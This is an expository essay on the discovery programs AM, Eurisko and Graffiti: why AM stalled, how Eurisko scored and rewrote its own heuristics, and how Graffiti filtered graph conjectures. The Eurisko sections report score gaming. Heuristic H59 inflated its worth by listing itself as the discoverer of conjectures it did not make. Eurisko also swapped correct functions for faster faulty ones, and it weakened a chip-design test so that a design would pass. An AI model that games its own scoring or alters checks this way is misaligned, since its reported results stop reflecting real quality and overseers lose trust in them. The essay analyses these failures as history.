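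AM's failures with fractions and remainders fit this diagnosis. Haase expected that a better version of Canonize could reach both, by grouping numbers to get remainders and grouping pairs of numbers to get fractions. Lenat's experiments also fit. AM could reach primes and multiplication by several routes, but it never found numbers when Lenat removed the concept of equality. It had only one method for getting to numbers, and it could not apply that method a second time.

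Haase's own program, Cyrano, replaced Canonize with an operation that produces the groups themselves. It turns a list of five elements into the class of all lists with five elements. Each class is a full concept, so Cyrano can apply the same operation to it again. Operations on lists also become operations on these classes, so joining lists automatically becomes addition.

This repair addresses the generator, and it makes choosing what to pursue more important, because a program that can keep building will have more to choose from. Haase's program, Cyrano, discarded a way of grouping if the groups overlapped so much that they hardly distinguished anything. Beyond that, Haase could only speculate about how to choose, because the program had not advanced far enough. He had explained one fault that limited AM, but he had not shown that a program without it would keep finding interesting things.

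### What the heuristics already contained

Lenat himself worried about AM's early successes because, as he writes in *Evaluating AM*, its heuristics and starting concepts in some sense "encode" its discoveries. If AM missed a concept, he could probably think of a reasonable rule that would lead to it. But if the rule led only to that concept, adding it would amount to putting the discovery into the program by hand, and AM would then appear to have found it by general methods. He thought it better to give up the discovery than to add such a rule.

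Lenat's way of collecting heuristics makes the worry serious. In the thesis, he describes how to take a known discovery, work backwards to simpler ideas, and write down whatever general rule connects them. He uses primes as his example, deriving the extreme-case heuristic that AM then used to create the concept of primes.

However, that heuristic led AM to disjoint sets and highly composite numbers as well as primes. It therefore passes the test he proposed, which is whether a rule has many applications and leads to many interesting results.

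Lenat counted an idea as a new discovery only if neither he nor the user had known it before, since his own knowledge might have shaped the heuristics without his noticing. Only the highly composite numbers and the version of Goldbach's conjecture for angles met this standard. It later turned out that Srinivasa Ramanujan had defined highly composite numbers in 1915 and had found the same regularity in their prime factors that AM found.

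If AM's heuristics already encoded its discoveries, that would also explain why it stopped. Lenat called heuristics "compiled hindsight". Rules he had distilled from the development of elementary mathematics could guide a program through that material and then give it nothing more to follow. Like a lack of new heuristics, this is a fault in the generator, but it also means AM deserves less credit for what it found before it stopped.

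Lenat had tried to give AM another source of ideas by adding small simulations of the physical world, which he called intuitions, so that it could run experiments. They modelled so little of the world that AM could derive only the relationships he had foreseen, and he removed the simulations. In 1987 he and Edward Feigenbaum argued that AM had stopped finding interesting things mainly because it lacked knowledge of the world. In a passage that Dietterich quotes, they conclude that the programs needed "a massive fraction of consensus reality", meaning the everyday knowledge that people share. Dietterich objected that AM had succeeded without any. Even so, AM might have needed such knowledge to go further.

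### How much did the user steer?

If users often redirected AM by naming concepts, its early successes may have depended heavily on their already knowing which concepts would matter.

In *Evaluating AM*, Lenat denies that AM depended on guidance from its user. He states that every discovery he reports came from an unguided run, and that the best possible guidance could make AM only two or three times faster. He adds that even this comparison was unfair, because the user would be leading AM along a path already known to succeed.

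His claim is hard to reconcile with the best-known trace in the thesis, in which a user names the primes just after AM has created them. The run was unguided only if the name was just a label, but Colton and colleagues report that naming a concept also raised its interest. The concept's worth had already risen sharply by then, so AM would probably have pursued primes anyway.

Haase points to another effect of naming. AM had made a class of lists of Ts, and Lenat connected them to the idea of quantity by calling them "Numbers". A reader who sees "Numbers" in AM's output naturally assumes everything the word normally means, including much that the program could not use.

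People also did much of the work on AM's best ideas. Lenat acknowledged that AM produced a couple of great concepts but could not develop them well, and that the interesting results came when he worked on them by hand. He could then give those results to AM, which could look for further concepts to investigate. He suggested this partnership might be the best use for such programs.

The explanation that AM depended on a user's steering puts the most blame on the interestingness score, since it implies that the score was too weak to guide the program. Steering explains the direction and speed of AM's progress better than it explains why that progress ended. When a user steered AM back to sets, it still found nothing beyond the elementary.

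### The program and its published description

In *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* (1984), Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued that researchers in artificial intelligence built large, impressive programs without always making clear what theory the programs contained. They used AM as an example, finding its techniques obscure despite its impressive performance.

Some of their points concerned gaps and inconsistencies in the thesis. For example, it did not make clear where AM kept the rules that suggested new tasks when the agenda ran low. Lenat replied that he had moved them several times and ended up with a single long list. Other rules had conditions that began "after trying to", which an ordinary if-then rule cannot test. Lenat explained that AM went through the relevant rules twice and kept a detailed record of its work on the task, so a rule could check whether the others had failed.

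A more serious criticism was that the rules in the thesis did not correspond to separate rules in the program. Lenat agreed that three rules on paper could be a single block of code. Counted as blocks of code, AM had about 150 rules, some of them very large, where the thesis described over 240. He had written in *Evaluating AM*, six years before the critique appeared, that many of the heuristics were interwoven.

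Ritchie and Hanna also pointed out obscure steps in AM's Lisp code, some of which Lenat himself had called hacks. Lenat conceded that these steps were central to how AM worked, because much of its power came from writing and testing tiny Lisp programs, but he denied that they were tricks for producing particular mathematical results. He said that by "hack" he had meant knowledge about writing code in Interlisp, the version of Lisp he used. Lenat and Brown's paper, which came directly after the critique in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, argued that the link between Lisp and mathematics was central to AM's success.

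The critique does not explain why AM stopped, but it weakens any explanation that relies on the thesis. The count of over 240 heuristics makes it seem that AM had a large stock of general, reusable methods. Canonize reads like one of them, but according to Haase its code could do the job only once. Haase still defended Lenat's way of working. He suggested that Ritchie and Hanna were theorists criticising an experimentalist, and that the field needed both.

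For decades, outsiders could not check any of this against the program. Lenat said he had kept no copy. In November 2023, a programmer who uses the name White_Flame searched for the file names Lenat had printed in his thesis and found them in SAILDART, an online archive of files from Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory. The files include the source code of both AM and EURISKO. White_Flame explains in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that a password had protected Lenat's files until his death.

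Another programmer has since run Eurisko on Medley, a revived version of Interlisp, "with almost no changes". The instructions seveno4 published with the code in *EURISKO* explain how to compile and start the program but include no discoveries. White_Flame doesn't mention running AM.

So far, the recovery has shown that Eurisko's code still works, but not why AM stopped. With a working copy of AM, researchers could repeat the famous run without naming the primes. They could also do the experiments Lenat thought too expensive, running AM without some of its heuristics, if they can first separate those heuristics in the code.

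## What happened when Eurisko could rewrite its own heuristics?

Lenat designed Eurisko to write for itself the heuristics that AM had lacked. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) states the project's assumption that discovering useful heuristics is much the same kind of task as discovering useful mathematical concepts.

AM used its heuristics to score concepts, and Lenat decided which heuristics were good. Eurisko also used heuristics to score other heuristics, and it could edit any of them.

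### Heuristics as records

Eurisko stored its knowledge as records divided into slots, much like AM's concepts and facets, and each heuristic was one of these records. *The Nature of Heuristics* (Lenat, 1980) shows one of AM's rules in this form. The rule deals with predicates that hardly anything satisfies.

| Slot | Entry |
|---|---|
| Condition | The predicate succeeds less than 5% as often as the average one |
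| Resources needed | 10 seconds of processor time and 300 cells of memory |
| New task | Find generalisations of the predicate |
| Changes to worth | Predicate down 10%, its specialisations down 50%, its generalisations up 20% |
| The rule's own worth | 600 |
| History | Three good conjectures and one bad, two good tasks and none bad |

If a predicate and its narrower and broader versions all had a worth of 500, this rule would lower the predicate to 450 and any narrower version to 250, and raise any broader version to 600. The record also lists "has the same length as" as a good result of the rule and "begins with the same element as" as a bad one.

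At first, Lenat gave each heuristic only two slots for code, IF and THEN, and many of these held more than a page of Lisp. These blocks were too large for Eurisko to edit successfully, so he broke them up over six years. For instance, many rules printed something near the end of their work, so he created a slot for final messages and moved the printing code there. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and the old editing operations began to produce a high percentage of usable heuristics. Eurisko could also define slots itself. When the slot for a circuit's parts grew to dozens or hundreds of entries, the program split it into separate slots for gates, wires and other kinds of part.

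Some heuristics existed mainly to write others. One that Lenat calls R22 looks for two slots in a record that can hold the same type of thing, then writes a heuristic that recommends studying cases where the two are equal. From the record for functions, R22 picked the two inputs and produced the rule for making them equal, which AM had used to derive squaring from multiplication. R22 also picked an input and the output, and produced a heuristic for finding the values that a function leaves unchanged. Both are good rules, but Eurisko had only rediscovered the one about equal inputs, which Lenat had written years before.

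Eurisko could also learn from a bad edit. In one run, it followed a rule for generalising heuristics with a long record of success and chose one called H12. H12 quickly checked several conditions joined by "and" before running a more exact test. Eurisko made a copy that joined the conditions with "or". The copy passed the quick check much more often but the exact test no more often, so running the exact test more often achieved nothing. Eurisko deleted the copy and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented it. Most of these were too sweeping, so the program followed each one only some of the time and recorded the results. A rule against replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions survived, as did a variant of a rule against generalising the quick check.

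Eurisko kept AM's agenda, with two changes. Each broad topic, such as number theory or games, had its own agenda, and Eurisko stayed with one topic for minutes or, rarely, days. It also rechecked the reasons for the top task before starting it. If some were out of date, the task's rating fell and another task could take its place. In AM, outdated reasons had kept their full weight.

### The worth of a thing and the worth of its record

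Lenat added 146 records to Eurisko by hand for a war game about fleets of spaceships. The record for the energy gun had two scores on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Worth measured how useful energy guns were on ships. MyWorth measured how useful the record itself was to Eurisko, based on factors such as how little processor time it had wasted, how many interesting analogies it had led to and how often changes to it had paid off. The prefix "My" worked the same way in other slots. A slot called Creator would have held the name of the energy gun's inventor, while MyCreator held the name of Lenat, who had typed in the record.

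The energy gun's Worth and MyWorth both started at 500. Eurisko spent some time looking for analogies between the gun and other weapons, found little and lowered MyWorth to 400. Worth fell to 100 because many simulated battles showed that enough armour made a ship immune to energy guns. Almost all ships then carried that much armour, and ships with the guns kept losing. With a single score, Eurisko might have stopped putting a good weapon on its ships merely because a search for analogies had failed.

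Eurisko could still identify the wrong cause of a loss. Energy guns cannot hit at long range, and from this it derived the heuristic that a weapon with no chance of hitting at one range is probably not worth having in large numbers. Lenat considered this a good heuristic, although the guns' main problem was armour.

The two scores are hard to separate for a heuristic because it works inside the program, so its value in its own field is largely its value to Eurisko. Simulated battles could correct the worth Eurisko assigned to a ship's gun. There was no such test for a mathematical heuristic, so its worth depended on how highly the program rated its results.

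### How Eurisko assigned credit

A program that scores its own heuristics must identify which ones helped produce a good concept or conjecture, a problem called credit assignment. Lenat's (1981) log of a run on 20 March 1981 shows how Eurisko handled it. Each task had a priority, reasons and a "CreditTo" list naming the heuristics behind the task.

The log shows Eurisko applying a heuristic, H1, to itself. H1 looks for operations that occasionally give valuable results but produce rubbish more than four-fifths of the time, and it proposes specialising them. H1's own results fitted this description, so in task 17 it proposed that Eurisko specialise H1. The proposal had a priority of 703 and was credited to H1. Eurisko tried changing six of H1's slots, one at a time, and credited each attempt to H1 and the heuristic that had chosen the slot. Five attempts produced new heuristics, H1-1 to H1-5.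 Another heuristic, H4, then proposed looking for uses of each one.

At least two of the five variants could not have made any difference to what H1 discovered. H1-1 had a different short description, and H1-4 had a different number in its instruction for printing messages. A log from 29 March in SAILDART (1981) shows Eurisko checking for this problem. It compared the most important slots of each new record with those of existing ones and destroyed the new record if it found no difference. In the first 90 tasks of that run, it made 11 new records and destroyed four. One was a copy of H4 that differed only in its description, which began "Plan new Plan concepts concepts about".

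In both logs, the program edited worth like any other entry. On 20 March it made two copies of the record for the slot "Abbrev" and changed their worth from 300 to 26 and 283. It also copied the record that described the Worth slot and lowered that record's worth from 300 to 272. On 29 March it did the same again, lowering the worth from 305 to 71, and then destroyed the copy as a duplicate.

Credit could also count against a heuristic. The log of 20 March contains part of the code of H2, whose description is "Kill a concept that leads to lots of garbage". After a task that created new records, H2 looked up their "Creditors", meaning whatever had helped to create them, and searched for those whose products had never led to anything. If such a creditor had a worth of 175 or less, H2 applied a set of hindsight rules to it and then deleted it.

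Lenat describes one case in which the scoring seems to have worked as he intended. A heuristic called R26 could trigger a lot of time-consuming work. When Eurisko applied R26 to itself, it produced a copy that ran only when there was plenty of processor time. The copy's worth rose as the original's fell, and Eurisko eventually archived the original.

### The heuristic that credited itself

One of the first heuristics Eurisko made, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999, nearly the highest possible. Lenat examined it excitedly but at first could not see what was so good about it. He then monitored it more closely and found that whenever the program made a new conjecture with a high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

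Lenat does not give the formula for rewarding discoverers, so this example of the trick uses invented numbers. Suppose every heuristic starts with a worth of 500, gains 50 points each time it is listed as a discoverer of a good conjecture, and cannot exceed 999.

1. Heuristic A produces a conjecture that gets a high worth. The list of discoverers contains only A.
2. The high worth satisfies H59's condition, so H59 runs and adds its name to the list.
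3. The program rewards everything on the list. A and H59 both rise to 550.
4. Heuristic B produces another good conjecture, and H59 adds its name again. B rises to 550 and H59 to 600.

H59 has the highest worth after only two conjectures. The table shows the standings after ten good conjectures, if A finds five, B three and C two.

| Heuristic | Conjectures found | Lists that include it | Worth |
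|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 750 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 650 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 600 |
| H59 | 0 | 10 | 999 |

Sharing the 50 points among the discoverers would not solve the problem. H59 would gain 25 points from each conjecture and finish at 750, while A, B and C would gain only half as much as before and finish at 625, 575 and 550. H59 was also unlikely to be penalized, because it added its name only to conjectures that already had a high worth. A heuristic like H2, which searched for the creators of useless records, would seldom have found it.

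Other things being equal, Eurisko was more likely to run heuristics with a higher worth. In the log of 20 March, H1 set the priority of a task it proposed by averaging its own worth with that of the concept involved, so for a concept with a worth of 500, raising the heuristic's worth from 500 to 999 would raise the task's priority from 500 to about 750. Eurisko also tended to generalise heuristics with a record of success, so a heuristic that had done nothing but collect credit could become a model for new ones. Lenat does not report any new heuristics modelled on H59.

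He also doesn't explain how H59 arose. The logs contain one kind of edit that might have produced it. While making variants of H1, Eurisko replaced the name H1 in a piece of code with the name of one of the variants. A similar substitution in a heuristic that recorded discoverers could have made that heuristic record itself as the discoverer.

Lenat found this kind of trick particularly difficult to prevent because heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code. Other heuristics could have changed any rule he might have added to detect false credit. He finally set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the program could not modify.

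Protecting this code was a retreat from the original design, in which even the procedure for choosing tasks was a set of editable records. Eurisko probably lost little by it, since its changes to its own control code had always produced bugs. Lenat does not say what the protected code contained or how well it worked. His account of H59 is one paragraph long, and White_Flame remarks that the papers on AM and Eurisko carefully avoided technical details of how he had built them. Someone may be able to check his account against the recovered source code.

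Another machine-made heuristic caused trouble without benefiting from it. During what Lenat calls a "daring but ill-advised experiment", Eurisko produced a rule to eliminate all machine-made heuristics because they were terrible. The rule exaggerated a reasonable observation, since most of the program's early attempts had been useless. But it also applied to itself, and by luck Eurisko chose it as one of the first to eliminate. If the program had reached it last, it would already have eliminated every other heuristic it had made. A fair system of credit would not have prevented this, because the fault was in the rule's instruction.

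### Five hundred hours of mathematics

Lenat first gave Eurisko the set theory concepts that AM had started with. He had worked with W. W. Bledsoe and Herbert Simon to condense most of AM's 243 heuristics into 50. Eurisko spent about half its time repeating many of AM's results and defining useful objects and operations. It spent another quarter on awful concepts, and the rest trying to make new heuristics and slots.

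Eurisko started with about 200 mathematical concepts. In about 500 hours it evaluated another 1,000 and rated 200 of them interesting. Lenat says that human inspection later confirmed this rating. He does not mention an inspection of the other 800, so the figures suggest that Eurisko accepted few dull concepts, but they do not show how many good ones it missed. Eurisko does not seem to have found mathematical concepts any faster than AM, whose runs lasted only a couple of hours, although the machines and tasks were different.

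The 200 included 11 valuable new heuristics and seven useful new types of slot. Four of the slots were for heuristics. Three of these dealt with the common problem of new functions turning out to be closely related to a constant function, the identity function, or the function from which Eurisko had made them. The fourth held the conjectures that a heuristic could make. Eurisko then added two slots to record how often a heuristic had used the fourth slot and how often the attempt had ended in an error.

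One of the 11 heuristics is to look for a fast way to compute an inverse function before using it even once. Eurisko derived it from cases such as multiplication, which is quick, while its inverse, finding every way to factorise a number, is slow. This is sensible advice about computing, but it would apply equally well outside number theory. Lenat writes that, "sadly", the program devised no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory.

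Lenat's 1980 paper gives an example of how general the new rules could be. For each concept, the program had listed the concepts used to define it and the concepts with which it shared good conjectures. The first list was usually part of the second, so the program linked the two slots. From then on, it would treat any concept and those used to define it as likely to share good conjectures. Since AM had defined primes by their divisors, Lenat argues that this rule would have led it to rank unique factorisation above Goldbach's conjecture. (AM's printed comments had already ranked them in that order.) The link was not specific to numbers. In another of Lenat's examples, the program defines "middle class" by income and then looks for conjectures about income, spending and interest earned.

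By Lenat's own account, Eurisko did not supply the heuristics he had first found missing in elementary mathematics. He suggests that so many great minds had explored the field that little remained for simple methods to find, and that his traditional way of representing it might have been too rigid.

The effort needed to test heuristics may also have contributed. Lenat estimates that testing a heuristic took about ten times as much effort as testing a concept, because Eurisko might first have to create and test a dozen concepts. Evidence about any one heuristic would therefore have accumulated slowly, and in mathematics it consisted largely of the program's own ratings of the concepts.

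### The fleet tournaments

Eurisko did better in a game, where results could be scored. In Trillion Credit Squadron, part of the science fiction game Traveller, each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet. The rules run to more than a hundred pages. A ship has about 50 parameters, and a fleet can include up to 100 different designs. The battles involve little tactical skill, so the better fleet usually wins.

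Lenat supplied a conventional fleet of 20 large ships, each with one huge weapon. The game's designers had used a mathematical model to work out the best fleet and had arrived at something similar. Eurisko then improved the fleet by repeating the following cycle:

- It changed the design, at first at random, and discarded any illegal result.
- It simulated a battle between two fleets, which took between 2 and 30 minutes.
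- It listed the differences between the winner and the loser, and wrote several possible rules that would each have favoured the winning design.
- It tested these rules on the records of earlier battles. If more than one passed, it built fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, and simulated more battles.
- It used the rules that survived to guide the next changes.

Sometimes fleet A beat fleet B, B beat C, and C beat A. Eurisko then kept all the rules involved but lowered their worth, and tried a very different design. It did produce many heuristics specific to this field, including some specific to one year's edition of the game's rules.

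Over time, the fleet came to consist mainly of slow, heavily armoured ships with many small missile weapons. One general lesson was to choose nearly extreme values. The final fleet had 96 ships out of a permitted 100, and most had an agility just above the minimum. In a typical battle against 20 large ships, Eurisko's side lost about 15 ships and sank five in the first exchange of fire. After four exchanges, it had 46 ships left and the enemy had one.

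Eurisko also made use of accidents. In one simulation, a bad fleet avoided defeat because the enemy could never hit its last ship, a tiny, very agile lifeboat. Eurisko added such a ship to its fleet. It then searched for a ship that could destroy an enemy's lifeboat, and added a couple of those too.

The fleet won the national tournament in July 1981, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before. Most opponents resigned after a round or two of fire. In the final, Lenat explained that if he began to lose, he could send out the unhittable ship, repair all the others behind it and start the battle again. His opponent surrendered without fighting. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Eurisko designed a fleet of fast ships with no armour, which also won.

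Eurisko spent 1,300 hours of processor time on the game. After every 12 hours or so of machine time, usually in the morning after an overnight run, Lenat went through the results, removing heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable and rewarding those he understood and liked. At that rate, he would have reviewed the program's work about a hundred times. Although he had designed Eurisko so that a user could make requests but not give orders, these reviews gave him far more control than a request would.

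Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%, and added that neither could have won alone. He credited the program with all the innovative designs and with recognising the importance of most of them. He said that he recognised the importance of the others and caught mistakes that would have wasted a great deal of time. One of those other designs was a fighter that could launch itself and so did not need a carrier. He reported that Eurisko found it more or less by accident and rated it too low.

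The contrast between the game and mathematics has more than one possible explanation. Battles tested Eurisko's ideas independently of its own ratings, but the game was also much less explored than number theory, and Lenat corrected the scores throughout. A long run without his reviews would have helped to separate these influences, but he reports none.

### Exploiting the game and exploiting the score

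Many of the winning ideas exploited loopholes. Under the 1981 rules, a hit reduced a ship's crew to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit still left enough people to run the ship.

Players also had to keep some ships away from the battle to carry fuel. Eurisko's side used warships for this and swapped them for damaged ships from the front line. The organisers made such swaps slower for 1982, but Lenat says that their changes created more loopholes than they removed. One new loophole was to have a damaged ship sink itself so that it would not reduce the fleet's agility.

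Lenat accepted that these discoveries might have little relevance to real naval design, but this did not trouble him because he wanted to win the tournament. He thought the program's lack of common sense had even helped, since most human designers followed rules that hold in real life.

The crew trick and H59 both gained points in a way nobody had foreseen, but they exploited different scores. The crew trick changed the ships in a way that gave them a real advantage under the rules of the game. It worked in the simulator and would have worked just as well in the tournament, where other people applied the rules. H59 did not improve a single conjecture, and its worth of 999 meant nothing outside Eurisko.

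A loophole in the game also does different damage from H59. It makes the game a less accurate model of real warfare, and the organisers could close it by changing the rules. Because of H59, the score no longer reflected the quality of the work, and Eurisko relied on that score to decide what to do next.

The two kinds of exploit could overlap because Eurisko ran its own simulations. Lenat had added three heuristics to manage the battles, which could declare a winner early if one side's advantage kept growing, or a draw if nothing was changing. These heuristics were ordinary records, so Eurisko could in principle have edited them to make a weak fleet appear to win. Lenat does not report that this happened, and a tournament would have exposed such a fleet.

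When Eurisko worked on Lisp programs, it exploited a measure that didn't fully account for correctness. One of its heuristics recommended replacing a function with any other that used fewer resources and could "often" do the same job. Eurisko therefore began to replace EQUAL, which checks whether two lists have the same contents, with EQ, which checks only whether they are the same object in memory. EQ was faster but sometimes gave the wrong answer. Some changes of this kind improved Eurisko's own code, but most were "downright bugs". Eurisko later defined a class of functions that were fast but dangerous.

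In chip design, Eurisko altered a test and then found a design that passed the altered version. Lenat describes a heuristic that splits definitions containing "and" and studies the parts separately. Eurisko applied it to code that checked the neighbours of each region on a rectangular grid. The earlier parts of the code made sure that a neighbour lay on the grid. Without them, Eurisko treated the right-hand edge as if it were joined to the left-hand edge, and it then produced a remarkably small flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit.

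Weakening the test was not the program's goal, and the design was correct for the altered grid. People found the error only when they examined the circuit. Lenat points out that the design would work in three dimensions if the ends of the strip of material were joined with a half-twist to make a Möbius strip.

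## How did Graffiti choose conjectures without scoring concepts?

Graffiti did not need to score its concepts because people chose them. Siemion Fajtlowicz supplied a list of graph invariants, which are numbers computed from a graph that don't depend on how the graph is drawn, and the program proposed inequalities between them. Unlike Eurisko, which had to rate its own concepts and rules, Graffiti only had to select which inequalities to print, and it did this by deleting the dull ones.

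In *Some History of the Development of Graffiti* (2005), Ermelinda DeLaVina reports that Fajtlowicz automated the work mainly to understand what makes a good conjecture. She joined the project as his student in the early 1990s. For her history, she read the old code and reran the 1980s version, so the figures given here for the early filters come from her demonstrations, not Fajtlowicz's own sessions.

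### A table of numbers

Graffiti worked from a table with a row for each stored graph and a column for each invariant. A companion program, Algernon, built the graphs and computed the values. The examples in this section use these invariants:

- The order of a graph is its number of vertices (points). The degree of a vertex is the number of edges (lines) that meet there, and a leaf is a vertex of degree one.
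- The distance between two vertices is the number of edges on the shortest route between them. The diameter is the largest distance in the graph. The radius is the distance from the most central vertex to the vertex farthest from it.
- The independence number is the size of the largest set of vertices with no edge between any two of them. It can take extremely long to compute for a large graph, so mathematicians look for bounds that are easier to compute.

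The 1980s version of Graffiti considered inequalities of three forms: I ≤ J, I ≤ J + K, and I + J ≤ K + L, where each letter stands for an invariant or the number 1. An inequality counted as a conjecture if no stored graph violated it. Memory limited the program to about 200 graphs and 200 invariants, and Fajtlowicz rarely used more than 80 graphs in a session. He wrote that more than half of the program consisted of heuristics for deleting conjectures that were true but trivial or otherwise uninteresting.

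Graffiti used only the numbers in each row, so the rows didn't have to represent graphs. It also made conjectures about whole numbers and, from 1990, about polygons.

### The 1980s filters

The irin filter deleted any inequality that followed from two others by transitivity. For example, the minimum degree of a graph is at most its average degree, which is at most its maximum degree, so the inequality between the minimum and the maximum adds nothing. When DeLaVina ran irin on 19 invariants and 164 graphs, it cut 52 inequalities to 23, six of which she considered interesting.

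Irin could detect a redundant inequality only if the table contained the invariant that fell between its two sides. One of DeLaVina's six conjectures was that the diameter is at most the bipartite number, which is the size of the largest part of a graph whose vertices can be split into two groups with no edges inside either group. This follows easily from a stronger fact about the longest path inside a graph, but the length of that path was not among the 19 invariants.

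The second filter, cncl, dealt with sums. It deleted an inequality if an invariant on the smaller side never exceeded an invariant on the larger side. For example, the radius never exceeds the diameter, so "the radius is at most the diameter plus the minimum degree" is true regardless of the minimum degree. DeLaVina added all sums of two invariants to her table and found 4,214 inequalities that fitted the data. Cncl reduced them to 152, and irin then reduced those to 115.

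Cncl let through the conjecture that a graph's diameter is at most its independence number plus its radius, because neither of these terms alone is always as large as the diameter. But the conjecture follows from two known facts: the diameter is at most twice the radius, and the radius is at most the independence number. Cncl could not combine facts in this way.

The third filter, echo, applied to conjectures about a special class of graphs. It deleted a conjecture if the same inequality held for a wider class that the user had named. Echo could still keep obvious conjectures. In a triangle-free graph, no two neighbours of a vertex have an edge between them, so the maximum degree equals the largest number of mutually unconnected neighbours that any vertex has. A conjecture that these two numbers are equal would pass echo because it depends on the absence of triangles. In a triangle, the numbers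 are 2 and 1. DeLaVina's first run of echo kept a conjecture about these two invariants, along with two others that were false.

The fourth filter, beagle, deleted inequalities between invariants that were too closely related. Each invariant had a name that showed how it was built up, and the program arranged the names in family trees and measured the distance between them. The minimum and maximum degree are at distance 2, because both are extremes of the same list of degrees. The maximum degree is at distance 5 from the girth of the complement. The complement joins exactly the pairs of vertices that the original graph does not, and its girth is the length of its shortest cycle. The user set the minimum distance for an inequality to be kept.

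DeLaVina tried several minimum distances on the 23 conjectures that irin had kept. A minimum of 5 left ten, including four of the six she thought interesting. That raised the share of interesting conjectures from about a quarter to 40% but removed the other two. A minimum of 7 left one conjecture, and 8 left none. The distance measure also depended on how people had named the invariants. By the time of her experiment the program's naming system had changed, and she had to restore the old names with a text editor before beagle would work.

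None of the four filters could show whether a conjecture was true beyond the stored graphs. In her largest demonstration, on triangle-free graphs with 117 invariants, DeLaVina ran irin and echo, then refuted at least 13 of the conjectures with nine new graphs. She added those graphs to the table and ran the filters again, which cut the 1,574 inequalities that fitted the data to 94. She then kept only the 61 with a touch number of at least 9, meaning that the two sides of the inequality were equal for at least nine stored graphs. Another program tested these 61 conjectures on about 22,500 small triangle-free graphs.

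The test refuted 42 of the 61. Of the other 19, eight were trivially true and two were easy to prove. Nine remained, but Shui-Tain Chen, an earlier student of Fajtlowicz, had disproved one of them in 1988.

### Forever and Whatever

In 1990 Fajtlowicz extended the program from sums to arbitrary algebraic expressions. There are infinitely many of these, so the program could no longer start by listing every inequality that fitted the data. A new procedure, Forever, generated expressions in pairs, looked for an inequality between them that held for the chosen class, and applied beagle and echo. Forever had no stopping rule. When DeLaVina ran it again for her history, she stopped it after about an hour, when it had made 374 conjectures.

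Another procedure, Whatever, chose its own classes of graphs. If two expressions were equal for a certain percentage of the stored graphs, the graphs for which they were equal could become a new class, unless the program already had an equivalent one. Whatever then made conjectures about each class, and it produced even more conjectures than Forever.

Fajtlowicz soon dropped both procedures and included none of their conjectures in *Written on the Wall*, the list he circulated to mathematicians. The procedures produced some correct statements, such as Forever's conjecture that the minimum degree is at most twice the matching number (the largest number of edges with no vertex in common). But the old filters tested conjectures mostly one at a time, and a filter that passes a fixed share of an endless stream of conjectures still passes infinitely many.

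### Informativeness before truth

Fajtlowicz's solution was to compare each candidate with the conjectures the program had already accepted. He proposed this method shortly before 1991 and developed it with DeLaVina. *Fajtlowicz's Graffiti*, a documentation page for the later program TxGraffiti, explains that the method is called the "Dalmatian heuristic" because each conjecture should touch a different spot in the data.

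The user chooses one invariant as the target, a class of graphs, and whether to look for upper or lower bounds. The program then repeats these steps:

1. It builds a new expression from the other invariants.
2. It checks whether the expression would give a closer bound than all the accepted ones for at least one stored graph. If not, it discards the expression as uninformative.
3. It checks whether the bound holds for every stored graph. If not, it discards it as false.
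4. It accepts the bound and removes any earlier bound that is no longer needed. It keeps the removed bounds on a separate list in case someone later refutes the new one.
5. It stops if every stored graph now has at least one accepted bound that gives its exact value.

A bound must pass both tests, so their order does not affect whether the program accepts it. But the order can save work, because the two tests may use different sets of graphs. In a demonstration by DeLaVina, the test for improvement used about 200 graphs and the test for truth used about 40,000.

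Earlier versions of Graffiti reported separate inequalities, but the Dalmatian version was meant to describe the target completely. If it finds lower bounds c₁, c₂ and c₃, together they form a further conjecture that the target always equals the largest of the three.

DeLaVina calls the stopping condition "Bingo". Davila uses the word to mean nearly the opposite, a search stuck in an endless loop, and cites a personal communication from DeLaVina. Her account is the better authority because she worked on the code and her diagram of the program labels the stopping condition "Bingo".

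### Four graphs and five candidates

A small example shows the procedure at work. The target is the independence number, and the program is looking for lower bounds that hold for all connected graphs. It has four stored graphs:

- P₅, a path of five vertices in a row
- K₁,₄, a star with one central vertex and four leaves
- C₆, a cycle of six vertices
- K₄, four vertices with an edge between every pair

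The independence numbers are 3, 4, 3 and 1. In the path, for example, the first, third and fifth vertices have no edges between them.

| Candidate lower bound | P₅ | K₁,₄ | C₆ | K₄ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radius | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | Accepted |
| Order ÷ (maximum degree + 1) | 1.67 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Rejected as uninformative |
| Maximum degree | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | Rejected as false |
| Number of leaves | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | Accepted |
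| Half of (diameter + 1), rounded up | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Accepted, and the search stops |

The radius is the first candidate, so it automatically counts as an improvement. It never exceeds the independence number in these four graphs, and it equals it for the cycle and K₄.

The order divided by one more than the maximum degree is a lower bound on the independence number of every graph, but the program rejects it because it is no better than the radius for any of the four graphs. The maximum degree passes this first test, since it gives 4 for the star, where the radius gives 1. It fails the second test because it gives 3 for K₄, whose independence number is 1.

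The number of leaves gives the exact value for the star. Only the path still lacks an exact bound, and (diameter + 1)/2, rounded up, provides one. Every graph now has an accepted bound equal to its independence number, so no further candidate could improve on the accepted bounds. The program stops with three conjectures.

Two of the bounds are true for all connected graphs. The bound on leaves is false, because a single edge has two leaves and an independence number of 1. If the user adds the single edge to the table and restarts the program, that bound fails, and the star again lacks an exact bound.

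The residue can supply one. To compute it, list the degrees from largest to smallest, remove the first, d, subtract 1 from each of the next d numbers, re-sort the list, and repeat until only zeros remain. The residue is the number of zeros. For the star, the list 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 becomes 0, 0, 0, 0 in one step, so the residue is 4. It is 2 for the path and the cycle, and 1 for K₄ and the single edge. One of Graffiti's conjectures was that the residue never exceeds the independence number, and Favaron, Mahéo and Saclé proved it in 1991.

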